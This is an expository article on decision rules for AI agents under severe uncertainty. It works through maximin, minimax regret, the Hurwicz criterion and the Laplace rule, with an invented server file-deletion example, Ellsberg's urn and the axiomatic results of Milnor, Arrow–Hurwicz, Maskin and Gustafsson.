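# Decision rules for AI agents under severe uncertainty: Hurwicz, maximin and minimax regret

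## Choosing when probabilities are missing

Decision theory studies how agents choose between options and how they ought to. An agent is anything that can represent its situation, evaluate possible outcomes and act, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. A smaller branch deals with severe uncertainty, where the agent can list the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for them, or only wide ranges. Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed several rules for this case. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcome, minimax regret by the most they could fall short of the best available choice, and the Hurwicz criterion by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes.

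These rules have a newer application in AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by acting on their own. These agents run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. Some of those actions can do irreparable damage, and often neither the agent nor anyone else can say how likely the damage is.

### The decision table

The usual starting point is a table, which Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, sets out with one row for each option and one column for each state of the world. A state is the set of facts that determine what each option leads to. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Each cell describes the consequence of one option in one state, and a number for how good that consequence is (its utility, here called the payoff) then replaces the description.

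In an invented example, an agent must free space on a server and has found a large folder of files. It can delete the files now, archive them by copying them to slower storage and then removing the originals, or ask the owner and leave the files alone.

| Option (invented illustration) | Files unused | In use and backed up | In use and not backed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 6 | −100 |
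| Archive first | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask the owner, leave the files alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Deleting the files gives the best outcome if nobody needs them. If someone does need them and a backup exists, restoring them repairs the damage with some effort. If no backup exists, the work is lost. Archiving takes time and storage, and in the third state it interrupts somebody's work until the files are restored, which cancels the benefit, but nothing is lost. Asking frees no space today in any state.

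A utility scale has no natural zero, so only the size of the differences matters. Deletion's utility is 2 higher than archiving's in the first column and 100 lower in the third.

Bradley notes that the agent's choice must not cause the states in the columns, a condition that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. If the owner makes a backup because the agent asked, "not backed up" is no longer independent of the agent's choice, and someone has to redraw the table.

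When the agent does have probabilities, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. That is the average of the option's payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state:

expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

If the probabilities of the three states are 90, 9.5 and 0.5 percent, deletion has an expected utility of 9.07, archiving 7.87 (rounded) and asking 3, so the agent should delete. If the probabilities are instead 90, 7 and 3 percent, deletion drops to 6.42 and archiving only to 7.69, so the agent should archive. Deletion beats archiving only when 2p₁ − p₂ − 100p₃ is above zero, which is impossible once p₃, the chance of destroying the only copy, exceeds 1 in 51, or just under 2 percent. The decision can therefore depend on whether a small probability is slightly below or above 2 percent, and agents are least likely to have good figures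 for small probabilities of disaster.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

How much an agent knows about the columns varies, and the theory has names for the main cases. On the server they would look like this:

- **Risk.** The agent knows the probabilities. The company has audited thousands of similar folders and has a reliable rate for each state.
- **Ambiguity.** The agent is unsure which probabilities are right. The audits agree on how many folders are unused, say, but contain nothing on backups.
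- **Complete ignorance.** The agent knows that the three states are possible and nothing more.

Bradley warns that writers draw these distinctions differently and sometimes swap the terms. The use of "uncertainty" varies most. Some writers use it for ignorance, while Bradley uses it for cases where the agent can reach its own judgement of the probabilities.

There is a long-standing objection to this whole classification. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, but Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage later argued, in effect, that a rational agent never faces unmeasurable uncertainty. The bets an agent will accept show its degrees of belief, and if its choices satisfy a few plausible axioms, an observer can infer probabilities from them, even for events with no statistics. One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that if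 two options have the same outcome in some state, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is.

Daniel Ellsberg answered in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with an example about an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg offers two choices, first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. Each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

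| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many of the people Ellsberg asked, informally and with time to think, preferred I to II and IV to III. No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and since yellow appears on both sides, that makes black more probable than red. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added on yellow. Whether these choices are a mistake is debatable, and experimenters have since argued over how common they are, but some people do make them deliberately.

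The urn falls between risk and complete ignorance. Ellsberg points out that the bettor can rule out many possibilities. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, the chance of black is some number b from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − b. The bettor therefore has a set of probability distributions, one for each value of b, and no good reason to single one out. This is a belief set, or credal set in much of the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. Each member computes expected utilities and revises its probabilities on new evidence in the ordinary way. The agent ends up with a range of expected utilities for an option instead of a single value.

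To make the server example match the urn, suppose the agent knows that 90 percent of such folders are unused but knows nothing about how the remaining 10 percent divides between backed up and not backed up. The expected utility is then between −1 and 9.6 for deleting, between 7.2 and 7.9 for archiving, and still 3 for asking. Some members of the committee would delete and others would archive, and the evidence does not show which of them is right.

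A follower of Savage can reply, as Ellsberg acknowledges, that the bettor could weigh the members of the committee against one another and merge them into one best estimate. That estimate would already include the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight afterwards would count them twice. Ellsberg grants that an agent can usually form such an estimate, but he argues that it can also ask how far to trust the estimate, and that the answer may reasonably matter when the stakes are high. He suggests that a best guess may shift from hour to hour, while the lowest expectation that still looks reasonable can be much more stable. This supports giving the range some weight, but it does not establish how much.

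### Why an AI agent may lack usable probabilities

A language model will give a probability for almost anything if asked. It is harder to judge whether a choice such as the one on the server should depend on that probability.

Probabilities are missing partly because an agent sent into a company's systems meets folder structures, habits and backup arrangements it has not seen before, and rates from elsewhere may not apply. More data does not always help. According to Ellsberg, ambiguity depends on the reliability and unanimity of information as well as its amount, so an agent with many conflicting records can face more ambiguity than one with a few reliable records that agree.

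A deeper difficulty is that the agent's world-models, its candidate accounts of how its surroundings behave, may all be wrong. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight on each candidate and shifts weight towards those that predict its observations well. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the strongest guarantees for this procedure hold only if the candidates include the true world or something close enough to it. They argue that this is implausible for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, and no list of models that a computer can handle will include a full description of it. The learner still updates, and may become confident in a wrong model. People also adapt to the agent. If owners learn that it always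 asks before deleting files, they may stop labelling the ones they need, so the agent's own behaviour makes its old statistics out of date.

The available data may not be enough to distinguish between even a few models. Suppose that in one model the nightly backup covers the disk in question, and in another it covers only the system disk. If nobody has ever tried to restore a file, every log entry the agent can read may fit both models. Aryal and colleagues describe an agent that treats such models as admissible without assigning them probabilities, so that the set of models amounts to a belief set.

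Their argument shows that certain guarantees lapse when the true model is missing, but that doesn't mean the agent's probabilities are worthless. A wrong model can predict most everyday events very well. Its probabilities are most doubtful for events that the agent has rarely or never observed, because the agent has had little or no data to correct them.

Rare disasters are the obvious case, because the worse a possible outcome is, the more experience it takes to show that it is rare enough to ignore. Suppose an agent has deleted 100 folders and never destroyed anything that anyone needed. If the true chance of disaster were 2 percent each time, and the cases were independent, it would still have a clean run of 100 about 13 percent of the time. The line between deleting and archiving is a rate of 1 in 51, and the agent needs about 150 clean deletions to rule out that rate at the usual 5 percent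 level. That may be feasible. But if the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the line would move to about 1 in 5,000, and the agent would need some 15,000 clean deletions, all of them relevantly similar to the next one.

Such errors are especially serious because the agent may get no chance to correct them. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo later at acceptable cost. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the state as well as the option. For example, deleting files is reversible if there is a good backup. It also depends on what cost is acceptable, since a specialist firm might recover a deleted disk for more than the files are worth. The agent on the server therefore doesn't know whether deletion is irreversible until it knows which state it is in.

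### Equal probabilities as a baseline

The oldest approach is to assign the same probability to every state without one, then maximise expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls this the Laplace rule, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed the underlying principle in 1774. In the server example, each state gets a probability of 1/3.

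- Delete now: (10 + 6 − 100) / 3 = −28
- Archive first: (8 + 7 + 0) / 3 = 5
- Ask the owner: (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 3

The agent therefore archives. This seems sensible, but it assumes a one-in-three chance of destroying the only copy, and that figure comes only from the number of columns.

The standard objection is that the result depends on how someone divided the states into columns. Suppose the agent splits "in use and not backed up" into four states, according to whether a database, a website, a payroll job or a research project depends on the files. The payoffs are the same in all four. There are now six states, archiving averages 15/6 = 2.5, and asking still gives 3, so the agent asks. It has learned nothing about the files and is more cautious only because it listed more things that might go wrong. If it had instead split "unused" into 51 kinds, it would have chosen to delete. This is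 a practical defect for an AI agent that draws up its own list of states, because rewording the problem can change what it does.

Gustafsson accepts that the rule has this weakness but argues that every plausible rule shares it. He shows that no rule can ignore the splitting of states and also satisfy four other conditions that he finds compelling. One of them, strong dominance, requires an agent to prefer an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. His conclusion depends on treating all four conditions as compulsory. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion do ignore splitting, because repeating a payoff changes neither the worst nor the best, but they violate strong dominance.

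The Laplace rule also has no setting for caution, which matters for an agent that can delete things. The states and payoffs determine its answer, so a designer who wants a more careful agent has to change one of them, and that change is hard for anyone else to see. The Hurwicz criterion does have such a setting, a weight between 0 and 1 on the worst case, which a company could publish and an auditor could check. However, one number may not be enough to describe how cautious such an agent is.

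## How the three rules work

Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion all work from the payoff table without probabilities, but they can lead to different actions, as they do with the server. An agent using maximin asks the owner, while an agent using minimax regret archives the files. An agent using the Hurwicz criterion may take any of the three actions, depending on the weight it gives to the worst case.

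### Maximin

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s. Maximin values each option at its worst payoff, and the agent takes the option with the highest value:

value of a = minₛ u(a, s)

On the server the worst payoffs are −100 for deleting, 0 for archiving and 3 for asking, so the agent asks.

Maximin goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who outlined it in 1939 and set out the mature theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In a typical problem from the book, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after examining only a sample, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. Wald counted outcomes as losses, so the inspector picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, and statisticians therefore call the rule "minimax". Changing the sign of the payoffs turns minimax into maximin.

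Wald thought the rule seemed reasonable, in general, for an experimenter who has no prior probabilities, and he also valued it because it helped him prove other theorems. He noticed that the problem has the same form as a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with Nature choosing the state and the experimenter choosing the procedure. He admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose. But since the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice, he called it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted that. The comparison fits better when there is a real adversary, such as someone who has planted misleading files for an AI agent to find, than in the server example, where nobody is working against the agent.

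Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax choice maximises expected utility under the least favourable probabilities. These probabilities measure how pessimistic the agent is. Archiving has a utility of at least 7 unless the files are in use with no backup. If p₃ is the probability of that state, the expected utility of archiving is at least 7(1 − p₃), which is above the 3 from asking whenever p₃ is below 4/7. So an agent that asks is acting as if there were at least a 57 percent chance that the folder holds the only copy of something in use, which few administrators would believe of an ordinary folder.

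Maximin also ignores how much an agent gives up to improve its worst case. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 1988) compares an option that pays 4.8 at worst and 6 at best with one that pays 4.7 at worst and 950 at best. An agent using maximin chooses the first option, gaining at most 0.1 and possibly giving up 944.

### Minimax regret

Pittarelli notes that Leonard Savage developed minimax regret for cases of this kind. The regret of an option in a state is the amount by which it falls short of the best option there:

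r(a, s) = (best payoff available in s) − u(a, s)

The agent finds each option's largest regret, maxₛ r(a, s), and chooses the option where this is smallest. On the server, the best payoffs are 10 if the files are unused, 7 if they are in use and backed up, and 3 if they are in use and not backed up. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Regret | Files unused | In use and backed up | In use and not backed up | Largest regret |
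|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0 | 1 | 103 | 103 |
| Archive first | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask the owner | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The agent archives. Archiving has a payoff 3 lower than asking if the files are in use with no backup, but if the files are unused, asking has a payoff 5 lower than archiving and 7 lower than deleting. Those last two differences don't affect maximin, because it depends only on each action's worst payoff, and the worst payoffs for archiving and deleting come when the files are in use with no backup.

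Savage presented the minimax regret rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes how Savage distinguished between a negative payoff and a shortfall from the best payoff available, which Wald had conflated. The two are equal only when the best available payoff in every state is zero. Savage called the shortfall "loss". In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he explains that he disliked the name "regret", which others had suggested, because it seemed to him charged with emotion and wrongly suggests that the agent will find out what it missed.

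He argued that using plain payoffs leads to such extreme pessimism that, in some problems, no amount of evidence would change what the agent does. The server example can be adapted to show this. Suppose the agent can first run a check that lowers its payoff by 1 and always reveals the true state. It then takes the best option, so its payoff is 9, 6 or 2, depending on the state. The worst of these is 2, which is lower than the 3 from asking straight away, so an agent using maximin declines the check. The regret from checking is 1 in every state, so an agent using minimax regret runs it.

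Savage defended the rule as a compromise for groups whose members disagree. He thought a single person didn't need it, because a single person always has some probabilities to go on. Suppose three administrators run the server, each certain of a different state. If the agent asks the owner, the administrator who is sure that nobody needs the files has a complaint of 7. If it deletes them, the one who is sure there is no backup has a complaint of 103. If it archives them, the largest complaint is only 3. According to Giocoli, Savage had hoped that minimax theory would provide a foundation for standard statistical methods, but by 1961 he was calling it an acknowledged failure. In his preface to the 1972 edition, Savage lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. By then he thought statistics should rely on personal probabilities instead.

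Economists still use maximin and minimax regret where data can only put limits on an effect. D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, applies them to the choice of who should receive a treatment, such as a place on a job training programme. Participants drop out of studies or go unrecorded, so the data may give only a range for the effect. In a hypothetical case, training changes a worker's income by anything from −1 to +3, and not training changes it by 0. Maximin leads to not training the worker, because training could lower their income. Minimax regret leads to training, because the largest possible regret is 1 with training and 3 without it. With data from a large American training study, D'Adamo found that allowing for such ranges led to substantially different rules for who should take part than methods that assume a single known effect.

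Wald and Savage both let the agent choose at random, which can lower the largest expected regret further. D'Adamo cites work by the economist Charles Manski showing that minimax regret leads to randomised treatment when the data don't show whether the treatment helps or harms. In the invented training case, picking three in four workers at random lowers the largest expected regret from 1 to 0.75. On the server, an agent that archives with probability 7/8 and otherwise asks lowers it from 3 to about 2.6. The gain is small, and an operator may well prefer an agent that does the same thing each time.

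Unlike the other two rules, minimax regret can rank the same options differently when another option is added or removed, even one the agent would not choose. This is because regret is measured against the best payoff in each column, and that payoff may belong to the added or removed option.

### The Hurwicz criterion

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed his criterion in February 1951. It appeared in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The agent scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs and takes the highest score:

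H(a) = α × minₛ u(a, s) + (1 − α) × maxₛ u(a, s)

The pessimism weight α ranges from 0 to 1. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz had in mind situations where the evidence is too weak to support any probabilities. He was more interested in the class of rules that depend only on the best and worst payoffs than in this formula, and he and Kenneth Arrow later gave a tidier version of the axioms that lead to that class. The class also includes rules whose weight varies, for instance by rising with the gap between an option's best and worst payoffs.

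The server scores are:

- Delete now: −100α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 110α
- Archive first: 0α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 8α
- Ask the owner: 3α + 3(1 − α) = 3

Each score is a straight line in α. It starts at the option's best payoff when α is 0 and falls to its worst payoff when α is 1. Deleting starts highest but falls much faster than archiving, and the two are equal when

10 − 110α = 8 − 8α, so 102α = 2 and α = 1/51, or about 0.02.

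Archiving and asking are equal when

8 − 8α = 3, so 8α = 5 and α = 0.625.

The agent therefore deletes when α is below 1/51, archives between 1/51 and 0.625, and asks above 0.625.

| α | Delete now | Archive first | Ask the owner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 3 | delete |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 7.92 | 3 | delete |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 3 | archive |
| 0.5 | −45 | 4 | 3 | archive |
| 0.7 | −67 | 2.4 | 3 | ask |
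| 1 | −100 | 0 | 3 | ask |

The Hurwicz criterion is the same as maximin when α = 1, because the best payoff then has zero weight. When α = 0, the worst payoff has zero weight and the criterion becomes maximax, which ranks options by their best payoff alone.

If one option is better than another by B in the best case and worse by W in the worst case, the agent switches between them at α = B / (B + W). This gives 2 / (2 + 100) for deleting against archiving and 5 / (5 + 3) for archiving against asking. The point at which the agent stops deleting depends on the size of the possible catastrophe, which is part of W.

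Expected utility also gave 1/51 earlier, as a limit on the chance of destroying the only copy. The two figures match because deleting and archiving both do best in the first column and worst in the third, so in this table α acts as the probability of the third state and 1 − α as the probability of the first. In tables where the options do worst in different states, there may be no single set of probabilities that matches the weights. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) interprets α more loosely, as the probability of getting an option's worst outcome, whichever state produces it. On that reading, an agent with a fixed α assigns the same probability to the worst outcome of every option.

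Anyone who sets α for an AI agent should also check whether it is the weight on the worst case or the best case. Denœux puts α on the worst case, as here, but the post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) puts it on the best. If an operator who wants a very cautious agent sets α to 0.99 but the software applies α to the best case, the worst case gets a weight of 0.01 and the agent deletes the files.

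The criterion also ignores everything between the two extremes. Jobst Heitzig, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a strategy worth 1 under every model of the world and a rival worth between 0 and 2. The rival is better in all but one of thousands of models, but an agent with α above 1/2 still takes the strategy worth 1. Heitzig suggests that minimax regret makes fuller use of the available information, but it doesn't favor the rival here, because each strategy can fall short of the other by at most 1 and their largest regrets are equal. Neither rule counts how many models favor each strategy. An agent that did count them would be back to using the Laplace rule, which depends on how someone drew up the list of models.

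### Why no weight reproduces minimax regret

On the server, an agent archives if it uses minimax regret or the Hurwicz criterion with α between 1/51 and 0.625. Minimax regret nevertheless differs from a moderate setting of the pessimism weight, as an example from Denœux shows. An investor chooses between shares in several companies, whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. Denœux removes one share because it is never better than another and sometimes worse, which leaves four.

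| Share | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 37 | 71 |
| B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 70 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 45 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 76 | 27 |

Minimax regret selects B, narrowly ahead of D. An investor using the Hurwicz rule would never choose B, whatever the value of α, because D has both a higher worst payoff (22 against 2) and a higher best payoff (76 against 70), so any weighted average of the two is higher for D. As α rises from 0 to 1, the investor buys C, then D from about 0.49, and finally A from 0.975.

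B does well on regret because it is the best share in Scenario 1, where it pays 27 more than D. Scenario 1 gives D its worst payoff, but B's payoff there is neither its worst nor its best. B's Hurwicz score, which uses only those two payoffs, would therefore be the same if B's payoff in Scenario 1 were 5 instead of 49. So a company can't make its agent limit regret by adjusting α.

Heitzig also proposes combining the two ideas by having the agent minimise a weighted average of each option's largest and smallest regret. In the server example, every option is the best one in some state, so its smallest regret is 0. The agent therefore still archives at any weight above 0 on the largest regret.

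### From states to belief sets

An agent is rarely as ignorant as these calculations assume. If it has a belief set, the rules carry over with expected utilities in place of payoffs. For each option the agent finds the lowest and the highest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, and scores the option by

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

Economists call this α-maxmin. Pittarelli traces the idea to another of Hurwicz's 1951 papers and notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find both ends of the range when the limits on the probabilities are linear. If the set contains a single distribution, the two ends are equal and the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, including those that put all their weight on a single state, the two ends are the worst and best payoffs and the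 rule is the original Hurwicz criterion.

With α = 1 the agent maximises its lowest expected utility. Pittarelli credits this rule to a 1979 work by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, though economists usually associate it with Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms in 1989. Minimax regret can also be applied to the set of distributions. For each distribution, the agent compares each option's expected utility with the best one available, and it picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall.

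Ellsberg's urn provides a short test of α-maxmin. A winning bet has a payoff of 3 and a losing bet has a payoff of 0, which keeps the numbers whole.

| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | α-maxmin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II (black) | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2α |
| III (red or yellow) | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2α |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bet I beats bet II when 1 > 2 − 2α, and bet IV beats bet III when 2 > 3 − 2α. Both conditions hold for any bettor whose α, the weight on the worst case, is above 1/2. Such a bettor chooses bets I and IV, and no single set of probabilities can explain both choices. A bettor with α below 1/2 prefers bets II and III, whose chances are unknown, and one with α equal to 1/2 is indifferent in both comparisons.

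In the server example, partial knowledge changes which action a given α selects. If the agent knows only that 90 percent of such folders are unused, the expected utility ranges worked out earlier give scores of 9.6 − 10.6α for deleting and 7.9 − 0.7α for archiving. The agent therefore deletes when α is below 17/99, or about 0.17, and archives when it is above. An agent with α set to 0.1 would have archived when it knew nothing, but now it deletes, although the chance of destroying the only copy may still be as high as 10 percent. Even the most cautious agent no longer asks, because the lowest expected utility of archiving, 7.2, is well above the 3 for asking.

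## What axioms prove about the rules

The three rules can lead to different actions on the server, but no single table can settle which rule an agent should use, because anyone who likes a rule can find a table where it does well. Decision theorists therefore also compare rules by axioms, which are conditions on how a rule ranks options in every possible table. One axiom is that the ranking must not depend on the options' names. A characterisation theorem proves that only one rule satisfies a given list of axioms, so anyone who rejects that rule must also reject at least one of the axioms.

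The theorem doesn't show that the axioms are right. It also takes the table as given, so it doesn't help an agent that has overlooked a state or entered the loss of somebody's work as −100 when −10,000 would be more accurate.

### Milnor's ten conditions

The standard comparison is John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum. Milnor checked four rules against ten conditions. In the table, bold marks the conditions that together single out a rule.

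| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordering:** the rule ranks all options, without cycles | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| **Symmetry:** the labels of options and states don't matter | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| **Better everywhere:** an option that is better in every state ranks higher | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
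| **Continuity:** an option that wins in a series of tables doesn't lose in the table they converge on | yes | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| **Scale:** changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't matter | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| **Added option:** a new option doesn't reorder the old ones | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| **Bonus:** adding the same amount to every option in one state doesn't matter | **yes** | no | no | **yes** |
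| **Split state:** dividing a state into identical copies doesn't matter | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| **Coin toss:** a toss between two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | **yes** | no | **yes** |
| **Dominated option:** a new option that is never better than some old one doesn't reorder the old ones | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

No rule can meet all ten conditions. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorems, one of which is that only the Laplace rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, better everywhere, added option and bonus together. But the Laplace rule fails the split-state condition.

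The bonus condition is a problem for the Hurwicz criterion. Suppose that in the third state, where the files are in use with no backup, the company gains an extra 10 whatever the agent does, because a customer has already paid for the project that uses the files. The payoffs in that column become −90 for deleting, 10 for archiving and 13 for asking. The differences between the options stay the same, so the regrets don't change, and an agent using minimax regret still archives. But an agent using maximin switches from asking to archiving, because the worst payoff is now 7 for archiving and still 3 for asking.

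With the Hurwicz criterion, the scores become 10 − 100α for deleting, 10 − 3α for archiving and 13 − 10α for asking. The agent asks when α is below 3/7, or about 0.43, and archives when it is above. In the original table, raising α moved the agent from archiving to asking, so an operator who raised α to make the agent ask more often would get the opposite result here.

A defender of the criterion can say that a pessimist gives most weight to the worst state, and that the bonus has moved archiving's worst payoff from the third state to the second. This position is consistent, but the agent can't affect the customer's payment, so it is hard to see why the payment should affect whether the agent asks before moving someone's files.

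### Why only the best and worst cases count

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, start from what complete ignorance means. They take it to mean that the agent has no prior information that sets any state apart from the others, and they don't assume a fixed list of states. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version of their theorem with four conditions:

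1. Preferences are transitive, so if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c.
2. An option that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good, and one that pays more in every state is better.
3. Moving an option's payoffs around among the states makes no difference.
4. If two options each pay the same in two of the states, merging those states makes no difference to how the options compare.

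The theorem is that any rule meeting these conditions treats two options as equally good if they have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff, and treats one as better if its worst and best payoffs are both higher.

The proof for three states is short. Archiving yields 8, 7 and 0 on the server, and three invented options yield only 8s and 0s.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
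| P | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| R | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Archive | 8 | 7 | 0 |

- P pays the same in states 2 and 3, and so does Q. Merging those states leaves P with (8, 0) and Q with (0, 8). These are the same payoffs in a different order, so P and Q are equally good.
- R has the same payoffs as Q in a different order, so R and Q are equally good. By transitivity, P and R are too.
- Archiving pays at least as much as P in every state, and R pays at least as much as archiving. Archiving therefore lies between two options that are equally good, and must be as good as both.

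The argument works with any number from 0 to 8 in place of the 7, and the same steps work for any worst and best payoff. An option with a worst payoff of 1 and a best payoff of 9 illustrates the other half of the theorem. It is as good as (9, 1, 1), which has a higher payoff than P in every state, so the option is better than archiving.

These conditions don't imply the Hurwicz formula, because they allow the weights to vary with the payoffs. Milnor's scale and continuity conditions fix the formula, and a single choice is then enough to determine α. If an agent is indifferent between an option that pays either 0 or 1 and a certain payoff of x, its α is 1 − x. The axioms hold equally well for any α from 0 to 1, so a company can't use them to decide whether to set its agent to 0.1 or 0.9.

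The theorem's drawback is that outcomes between the best and the worst never count. Archiving and P have the same Hurwicz score, 8 − 8α, although archiving's payoff is 7 higher in the second state and never lower. This violates strong dominance. An operator can repair this case by having the agent discard dominated options before applying the rule. The repaired rule is no longer continuous, so a tiny change in one payoff can reverse a clear preference, but that seems a minor problem for a practical agent.

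The repair doesn't help if P's best payoff rises from 8 to 8.1. P is then no longer dominated, and it scores higher than archiving for every α below 1. An agent choosing between the two would give up 7 in the second state for an extra 0.1 in the first.

The coin-toss condition conflicts with using α to give weight to the best payoff. Suppose two options pay (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0). They are equally good, and a fair coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (0, 4, 4). The condition makes the toss at least as good as either option. But if only worst and best payoffs count, an option that ranges from 0 to 4 is then as good as one that ranges from 0 to 8. Repeating the argument reduces the 4 to 2, then to 1 and so on, and continuity then makes the original options worth no more than a certain 0. The best payoff therefore gets no weight, which leaves maximin. Maskin adapts this argument from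 Milnor's proof.

Anyone who sets α below 1 must therefore accept that a coin toss between two options can be worse than either option. When α is 0.25, each option scores 6 and the toss scores 3. This is odd, because the toss always ends in one of the two options. It makes little practical difference to an agent that never randomises, but it weakens the idea that a moderate α is a sensible compromise between extremes.

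All these results assume that the sizes of the payoffs mean something. The usual method of defining them, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, relies on an agent's preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin finds it a bit odd to base a theory without probabilities on this method. If the agent can only rank outcomes from worse to better, the Hurwicz formula makes no sense, because it averages numbers whose sizes are arbitrary.

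Maskin shows that, given enough distinct levels of outcome, a short list of conditions that includes strong dominance leaves only two rules. One is leximin, which compares the worst outcomes first and breaks ties with the second worst, then the third worst, and so on. The other starts from the best outcome and works down. The conditions allow no rule between these two that a pessimism weight could select, so a company that publishes such a weight also has to defend the sizes of its payoffs.

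### Gustafsson's impossibility proof

Strong dominance is a very natural requirement, but Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy it together with transitivity and the symmetry, added-option and split-state conditions. His symmetry condition is weaker than Milnor's. It requires only that two options be equally good if they are the only ones available and one has the other's payoffs with two states swapped.

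The proof uses three options, here called X, Y and Z, in four tables.

| Table | Option | State 1 | State 2 | Copy of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | X | 2 | 1 | |
| | Y | 1 | 2 | |
| State 2 split | X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z added | X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X removed | Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. In the two-state table, X and Y have the same payoffs with the states swapped. By symmetry they are equally good.
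2. Splitting state 2 makes no difference, so X and Y are still equally good.
3. Adding Z doesn't affect how X and Y compare, so they are equally good in the table with all three options.
4. With X removed, Y and Z have the same payoffs with state 1 and the copy of state 2 swapped. By symmetry they are equally good, and putting X back doesn't change that.
5. With all three options present, X is as good as Y and Y is as good as Z, so by transitivity X is as good as Z.

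But Z has the same payoff as X in state 1 and in the copy of state 2, and a higher payoff in state 2. So Z is better than X by strong dominance, which contradicts the last step.

The table with all three options shows how each rule avoids the contradiction.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 1 | 1 | 1 | strong dominance |
| Hurwicz (score) | 2 − α | 2 − α | 2 − α | strong dominance |
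| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1 | 1 | 1 | strong dominance and added option |
| Laplace (average) | 4/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | split state |

Leximin also violates the split-state condition. It ranks Z above X because Z's second-worst payoff is higher, but splitting a state in two can make an act's worst payoff its second-worst as well.

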